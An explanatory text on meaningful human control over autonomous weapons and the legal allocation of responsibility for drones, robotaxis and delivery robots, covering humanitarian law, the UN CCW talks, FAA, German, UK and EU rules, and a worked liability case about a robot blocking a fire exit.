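The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. It means that people should know enough about a weapon, and keep enough power over it, to answer for its use. Many governments accept some version of this principle but disagree about which decisions it covers.

#### A person approves every attack

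On the strictest view, the machine may search, recommend and aim, but a person must approve each target. The best argument for this is that nobody can list every exception beforehand. A person looking at a truck may notice that its crew is trying to surrender, or that children are riding in the back, even if no programmer thought of either. Requiring approval also makes it clear who made the decision.

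The main objection is that people can come to approve attacks by habit, as they can with a warehouse planner's orders, and six seconds per target leaves little time to question each one. The rule is also hardest to keep where jamming is heaviest, which is where armed forces most want drones that can act alone. Supporters can reply that an attack too fast for anyone to judge is too large, and that the officer should launch fewer drones. This is a good answer on legal and moral grounds, but it will put a commander at a disadvantage against an opponent who accepts no such limit.

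#### People set the limits

Another view is that people keep control by restricting an attack's area, duration and types of target, and the machine chooses within those limits. The strongest argument for this view is that commanders can set the limits carefully, before they are under pressure, and the limits still work without a radio link. A ten-minute attack on radar stations in an empty stretch of sea gives the machine little chance to make a terrible mistake.

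Conditions inside the limits can still change. Suppose that civilian vehicles use the road between the two bridges at random, six times an hour on average. During a 30-minute attack, the commander should expect three, and the chance that none appears is 5 per cent. Shortening the attack to five minutes raises that chance to 61 per cent. Time limits therefore greatly reduce the danger, but even a short attack relies on the drones to tell a bus from a military truck.

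The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favours strict limits of this kind. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. This would rule out attacking a house that soldiers are using as a command post, because the house is a military objective only while they are there, and a drone may be unable to tell when they have left.

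#### The commander who launches answers for the result

A more permissive view is that humans exercise control when they decide whether to launch. Commanders already answer for artillery shells they cannot call back and for troops they cannot reach. Making one commander responsible for everything the swarm does gives them a strong reason to test it, restrict it and sometimes decide not to launch it. It also prevents the commander, the operator and the manufacturer from blaming one another.

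The objection is that holding commanders responsible after an attack does not make up for their not knowing beforehand what the swarm would do. A shell's path is predictable, but a swarm may select a target that its commander had no reason to expect. Punishing the commander for that choice may be unfair, yet otherwise nobody may be responsible, a problem that lawyers call the responsibility gap.

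#### Combining them

These views conflict less than the debate suggests, because each suits different circumstances. Limits on area, time and target should apply to every attack, since they are the only form of control that still works when the communication link is lost. In a town, where civilians and soldiers are close together, limits alone are too crude and a person should also approve each target. The commander's responsibility for the launch should accompany both controls, but it means little unless the commander understood what the swarm might do.

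Reassigning drones after launch makes every form of human control harder to apply. An approval given for one drone may not suit another that takes over its task, limits that are safe for one warhead may be unsafe for a larger one, and a commander who knows how each drone behaves may still misjudge the group. Before launch, the commander should be able to say which objects the swarm could attack, with which weapons, and until when. A commander who can say only that it will attack whatever it finds does not know enough to take responsibility for the attack.

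### The rules in force

Autonomous weapons are subject to international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight a war. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. None of these rules mentions swarms or explicitly requires a person to approve each target.

The laws of war still restrict what a commander can leave to software. Distinction requires drones that can recognise the target in the conditions at hand, including smoke and poor light. Proportionality is harder to assess, because the military value of a truck depends on the rest of the battle, which a drone cannot see. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires those in charge to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians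 would be excessive. This duty is difficult to fulfil if nobody can observe or stop the attack. The United States and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the protocol, though many of its rules bind them as customary law.

American forces must also follow Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every target.

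Instead, the directive relies on testing and on approval by senior officials, who normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles. A weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it should break off or get further instructions from the operator. The 2012 edition also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets when communication failed.

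"Appropriate" is open to interpretation. A commander could argue that very little human judgement is appropriate against warships in open water, but much more in a city. The department can also amend the directive, or waive the senior review for urgent military need, without a vote in Congress. Anyone assessing an American swarm should therefore ask which edition of the directive applied, whether officials granted a waiver, and whether the review covered the group or only a single drone.

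### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting what a future agreement might contain. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) would have had states refrain from acquiring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, except for the few needed for training and developing countermeasures. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

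The experts reached consensus on a final version in early September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised it at a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it covers what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, the human judgement needed to comply with the law, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December draft is therefore an unreliable guide to the final wording.

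The final text distinguishes between a specific group of targets and a class of targets, which matters particularly for swarms. The chair explained the difference at the session of 4 September, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. If attack planners have identified a particular formation, they have chosen the group themselves. If they name a class, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, the system counts as an autonomous weapon. The test depends on what the system can do, not on its intended purpose. A swarm would probably fall outside the definition if it can only divide ten chosen trucks among its robots, but would probably fall within it if it can add an eleventh.

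Governments also disagree about what the required control means. Turkey put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide its form, and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. More precise weapons might, but that possibility is a reason to test the claim in public and does not justify letting each state set its own test.

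#### The November 2026 conference

Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 states, including 66 members of the convention, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

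The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Members agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV.

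About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates looked for a compromise.

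The positions of some other military powers are less clear. Antena 3 lists China, Iran, Ukraine and European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany and Turkey, along with Japan and South Korea, among those that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. Antena 3 does not explain the contradiction, but some governments may be willing to discuss a protocol without wanting it to bind them.

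The two-year mandate keeps the major military powers in the talks, where they can still veto any agreement. Governments that want faster progress could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the cluster munitions ban.

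## Assigning legal responsibility

Someone hurt by a delivery drone or a warehouse robot usually wants compensation, while a regulator may want to fine the company or stop its service. Both need to know who is responsible for what the machine does. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether there is always someone responsible.

### Whether anyone is to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker of an ordinary lift meets this condition, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour as it works, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Blaming either would be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame itself.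 Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

His argument also applies to robots that don't learn if their behaviour is emergent, because a jam that appears in no single robot's program is hard for anyone to foresee. But people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. Suppose a company's robots make 10,000 deliveries a week, and one delivery in 5,000 ends with a robot stuck in a doorway. The company cannot predict which doorways will be blocked, but it can expect two such incidents a week. It chose to run the service knowing this, and it can be held responsible for that choice.

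The political scientist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty in 1980, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that outsiders often cannot tell who is responsible for the result. Robot collectives have the same problem. One person draws the map, another sets the values in an auction, a third decides how many supervisors are on duty, and a fourth approves a route. Several may have been careless, and good logs can help identify them. Logs are less helpful with Matthias's gap, because in those cases everyone acted sensibly.

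In practice, the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system and its maker.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, comes close to her description. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and weak oversight of its test drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver, the only one to face criminal charges, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She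 bore some of the blame, since watching the road was her job, but Uber had asked her to spend hours watching a machine that nearly always works, a task people do badly.

### Deciding in advance who pays

Lawmakers can answer the philosophers in practice by deciding beforehand who is legally responsible. Many legal systems make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, and make employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work. Lawmakers usually choose the party that profits from an activity, controls its risks or can most easily insure against them, which for a robot fleet is generally the operating company.

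Some gaps in legal responsibility are easy to close. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind the automated driving.

Deciding who pays compensation does not determine who is to blame. John Danaher, another philosopher, argued in 2016 that people also want someone to punish, and that there may be no suitable person when a robot causes harm. Companies can treat compensation as a running cost. If claims over blocked doorways cost a company $50,000 a year and another supervisor to keep them clear would cost $60,000, the company saves money by leaving them blocked. Regulators therefore also need the power to impose fines and withdraw licences.

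### Three legal designs

The law can hold a named person responsible for each machine, license a company to take responsibility for a whole fleet, or make the manufacturer liable for defects. Many countries combine these approaches.

#### A named person

American rules for drones under 55 pounds, set out in eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), require a remote pilot in command for every flight. This person is "directly responsible" for the operation and has the final say over it. The pilot must check the drone before take-off and make sure it would not endanger anyone unduly if it went out of control for any reason. The pilot must report a serious injury, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone, within ten days. One person may fly only one drone at a time.

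The FAA can waive its limit of one drone per pilot if it finds that the operation would be safe, but the pilot's responsibility is not on the list of rules it can waive. A pilot flying four drones is therefore responsible for all four, including three that the pilot may not be watching. This could easily create a "moral crumple zone", in which the pilot is blamed for failures they had little control over.

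The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2026-01878* makes a "Responsible Person", in addition to the pilot, directly responsible for the safety of operations under the waiver. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for UAV Pro, a Virginia company, allows one pilot to fly several drones and also names a Responsible Person. A company with such a waiver should write down whether the pilot or the Responsible Person decides how many drones take off.

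Germany's law on autonomous driving, in force since July 2021, requires driverless cars to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor must judge a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the car signals for a decision, and contact the passengers if the car stops in its minimal risk condition.

If the car hurts someone, the victim can claim from its keeper, usually the operating company, without proving that anyone was careless. The technical supervisor is liable only for their own fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover the supervisor too. The company therefore bears most of the cost, even though the supervisor has duties. German law normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour from the keeper's strict liability. The exemption does not apply to autonomous vehicles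 while they are driving themselves, so keepers of slow delivery vehicles can be strictly liable.

#### A licensed company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two roles for companies. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles. Regulators can fine a company, order it to put things right, and suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

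Disputes are likely where the two roles meet. Suppose a car stops at a traffic light that is out because its software needs advice, then waits nine minutes for an agent. The stop is a driving problem, but the wait is an operating one. An injured person doesn't have to settle this question to be compensated, because under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays the victim and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

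Most of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the operator licence does not yet exist as of December 2026.

#### The manufacturer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were not careless. It expressly counts software as a product, so a program that plans routes for a robot fleet can itself be defective. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their updates introduce after the sale.

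A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effect of other products that will work with it. A manufacturer that sold robots to work in groups would therefore have a weak defence against a claim over a corridor deadlock if it relied on tests of each robot alone.

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not lost profits or damage to property used only for work. A shop that loses a day's trade because a robot blocks its doorway must therefore rely on other laws.

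EU states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. A robot sold in 2025 remains under the 1985 rules, so a company that replaces its robots gradually will have a fleet covered by both sets of rules.

| Law | Who answers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | The remote pilot, for each drone | In force |
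| German autonomous driving law | The keeper pays; the technical supervisor has personal duties | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The self-driving entity and the licensed operator | Passed; full start planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US Part 108 | The operating company | Final rule under review at the start of the month |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | National laws due by 9 December; new products only |

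### Who would answer under Part 108

The FAA's proposed Part 108, which covers drones flown beyond the operator's sight, would move responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Each company would appoint an operations supervisor to be responsible for overall safety, regulatory compliance and staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones and step in when necessary.

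Neither job would require a pilot's certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, but the people who hold them would undergo security checks, which could include fingerprints and criminal records. The company would have to record who was assigned to each flight and report events such as unplanned landings, lost communication and failures of an automated data service. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need only a permit, while larger operations would need an operating certificate, which involves a closer review and a formal safety management system.

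Nilsson summarises the proposal's standard as no more aircraft than a coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The proposal sets no fixed number. Including emergencies could greatly lower the limit. A coordinator who can supervise 20 drones on a calm day, but only five when a storm forces them all to return at once, should be limited to five.

Many commenters objected to the limited powers of coordinators, who would give high-level commands through automated systems but would not steer the drones. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), industry groups and operators argued that this removes human intervention as a safeguard and would ground existing services that rely on skilled pilots. If they are right about the coordinator's powers, that is another reason to hold the company responsible, because it would be unfair to blame a coordinator for a collision that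 only manual steering could have prevented.

Making the company responsible also has a weakness, because the FAA could not act directly against a careless flight coordinator, who would have no certificate to revoke as a pilot does. If the company kept the coordinator on, the FAA would have to act against the company, and suspending a large delivery service over one employee would be drastic. A rule that let the FAA bar individuals from the job would be more proportionate.

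At the start of December 2026, the final rule was still under review at the White House, with a legal deadline of 7 December, according to AVweb. A 2024 law set that deadline by giving the FAA 16 months from publication of the proposal. An executive order had set an earlier deadline of April 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025), which the FAA missed. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the rule's contents were not public when the FAA sent it for review in July. The staffing duties may therefore differ from those in the proposal, and companies should not yet sign contracts that depend on them.

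### Legal limits on robots per person

In the United States, a person may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. One FAA waiver lets a pilot fly several at once out of sight, over people and over moving vehicles. Paradis, Jordan and colleagues, in *Textual and Network Analysis of Part 107 Waivers*, counted 141 waivers of the one-drone rule.

Four drones per pilot is the best-known ratio, but no regulation sets it. According to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, FAA staff told a conference in March 2026 that they judge applications from police and fire services case by case and typically allow about four. The drone maker Skydio says in a sponsored article, *The BVLOS revolution continues* (2026), that 12 more public agencies received four-drone waivers that month, including the New York and San Francisco police. DroneXL (2026) notes that the announcement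 did not include the waivers' specific conditions. The security company Sunflower Labs has announced a waiver for six drones (Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*), and light shows put hundreds under one pilot.

Supervising four drones can also involve very different amounts of work. In one use that Skydio describes, a fresh drone flies out to relieve one with a low battery, and software handles both journeys. The pilot has only one scene to watch. Four drones at four separate emergencies would be much harder to supervise, even though the ratio of drones to pilots is the same.

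According to Zoldi, applicants must show that going from one drone to three does not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely. If this means total risk, each of the three drones has to be three times as safe as the single drone was. If it means risk per flight, each only has to be as safe as the single drone was. An applicant should ask the FAA which it means before collecting data.

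In December 2023, China's transport ministry published trial guidelines that allow driverless taxis to have remote safety operators instead of someone on board, if the city agrees, with at least one operator for every three cars. That requirement has since loosened, according to a newsletter quoted by Human Progress (2026), which does not identify the new rule. According to the same newsletter, Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported one operator for every 20 cars in early 2025 and aimed for one per 30 by the end of that year.

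A fleet of 400 cars, about the size of Apollo Go's in Wuhan, would need 134 operators on duty at one per three cars, or 20 at one per 20 cars. If 100 cars stopped at once, each of the 20 operators would have five to deal with, which could be manageable as long as the cars were still connected.

A fixed ratio is easy for an inspector to check, but it doesn't adjust for better software or streets that are harder to navigate. A standard like Part 108's can adjust for both, but the inspector then has to argue with the company about what is safe. A regulator could combine the two by setting a low default ratio and letting a company exceed it if the response times in its own logs are acceptable during the busiest hours.

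### The Senate dispute over Waymo's staff abroad

A supervisor may also work in another country. At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some of the people who advise its cars are in the Philippines (*Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*, The Straits Times, 2026). Senator Edward Markey objected on grounds of safety, security and jobs.

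On safety, Markey said that information could reach the workers late and that they might not know American roads. Peña replied that the workers only give guidance and that Waymo's system is always in charge of the driving. Two weeks later, Waymo published its delay figures and pointed to its licence requirement and its reviews of agents' driving history. This answers only part of Markey's objection, because neither Waymo's post nor The Straits Times specifies which country must issue the licence, and a Philippine licence would not show that someone can interpret the signs at an American school crossing.

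Markey's security concern was that hackers could exploit the arrangement. Waymo says it checks agents' criminal records and tests them for drugs, and it keeps its Event Response Team in the United States. Background checks reduce the risk of a dishonest employee but don't stop an outsider from breaking into the connection, which could also happen with staff in Arizona.

The company's answer on jobs was its weakest. Markey criticised companies that automate driving jobs and then rely on lower-paid workers abroad. A spokesman said that hiring in the Philippines was part of expanding worldwide, but declined to say how many agents worked there. He explained why the company hires abroad but did not address who loses by it. Whether American drivers deserve protection is a political question that better latency figures won't settle.

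Peña's statement that Waymo is always in charge of the driving was the most useful part of the hearing for an injured person, because it makes it harder for the company to blame an agent whose advice the car accepted. American courts would also struggle to compel a witness in the Philippines to appear, which is another reason for the company to take legal responsibility for its agents' advice and keep a full record of it.

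### A robot at a fire exit

Suppose a courier company runs 40 delivery robots in a shopping centre. One evening a lift breaks down, and the company's only supervisor receives 30 alerts within a minute. One robot proposes a detour that ends in a side corridor. The supervisor approves it after four seconds, and the robot stops in front of a fire exit. Ten minutes later the fire alarm goes off. People find the door blocked and turn back. A shopper falls in the crowd, breaks her wrist and claims €40,000.

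A court would judge the supervisor by what a reasonable person would have done with the same screen and the same 30 alerts. If each alert takes 20 seconds to check properly, all 30 take ten minutes, and the supervisor could not have checked them all properly if the company required an answer to every alert within a minute. If the map did not show the exit, checking for longer would have made no difference. A supervisor who dismissed a clear warning would have a much weaker defence.

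The shopper would probably not pursue the supervisor anyway, since the company has insurance and more money. In some countries, though, an employer can try to recover what it paid from the employee. English law has allowed this in principle since a 1957 case about a lorry driver, although insurers later agreed not to do it unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. German courts protect employees from this if they were only slightly careless.

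The operating company generally has to pay for a mistake its employee made at work. The shopper can also argue that the company itself was careless to leave one person in charge of 40 robots. This argument is strong if the company's logs show similar bursts of alerts on six other evenings that month. It also lets her win without blaming the supervisor. The company may reply that an outside agency employed the supervisor, or that the robot's software should never have proposed the corridor.

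The claim against the manufacturer depends largely on the map. If the company had loaded the building's fire plan and the software still chose the exit as a place to stop, the product was probably defective. If nobody had loaded the plan, the manufacturer will say the robot worked correctly with the information it had. The shopper can answer that a robot sold for public buildings should not operate until somebody has marked the exits. In an EU country, the new directive would help her get the software records if the robot went on the market after 9 December 2026. If the courier company had substantially rewritten the route planner, it might count as the manufacturer.

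The shopping centre, as the site owner, has duties of its own. In England, whoever is responsible for such premises must keep emergency exits clear at all times, and American workplace rules also require unobstructed exit routes. The centre would have a fair excuse if the robot had arrived ten seconds before the alarm, but in ten minutes a guard could have noticed it. The courier company bears more of the responsibility if a guard did notice the robot but could not move it because its wheels were locked and nobody at the company answered the phone.

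A court might assign 60 per cent of the responsibility to the operating company (€24,000), 25 per cent to the manufacturer (€10,000) and 15 per cent to the centre (€6,000). In many legal systems, the shopper could collect the whole €40,000 from any one of them, which could then recover the others' shares from them. If the manufacturer were bankrupt, the other two would bear its share. In systems where each party owes only its own share, the manufacturer's bankruptcy would leave the shopper with €30,000. Joint liability therefore protects victims from the problem of many hands, but it sometimes makes a company pay for someone else's mistake.

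### What to settle beforehand

The courier company, the manufacturer and the shopping centre could avoid many of these arguments with a contract that covers the following points:

- who marks the exits and other places where robots may not stop, and who updates the map when the building changes;
- how many unanswered alerts one supervisor may have, and what the robots do above that number, such as refusing new jobs;
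- how a guard can release the wheels and push a robot away without waiting for permission;
- who must approve software changes, and who keeps the earlier version;
- how long each party keeps its records, and how quickly it must hand them over after an accident;
- which insurer pays an injured person first, and how the parties divide the cost afterwards;
- that the company will not recover money from a supervisor who did not intend harm.

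Such a contract only divides the cost among the parties that sign it. The shopper did not sign it, so she can still sue any of them, and under the EU directive a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape its liability to her.

The incident procedure should begin by helping the people in danger. Anyone on site may move the robot, and the control room keeps other robots out of the corridor. Someone other than the supervisor then saves the logs, the sensor recordings and a copy of what the supervisor's screen showed, before the robots overwrite them. One named person should be responsible for legal reports, because deadlines such as the ten days under Part 107 can be missed while everyone is busy.

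Before disciplining anyone, the company should replay the 30 alerts to ten other supervisors who don't know what happened. If seven of them approve the same detour, the main fault is in the workload or the screen, and punishing one person would not correct it for the next shift.

The company also has to decide what to tell the public. After the San Francisco blackout, Bryant Walker Smith urged Waymo to explain what happened and why, what it did not yet know, and when and how it had carried out its remedies. Lawyers may advise against this, because an early explanation can become evidence in court. A company can settle that disagreement in advance by naming a manager who must publish the known facts and the cause by set deadlines, for example one week for the facts and two months for the cause.
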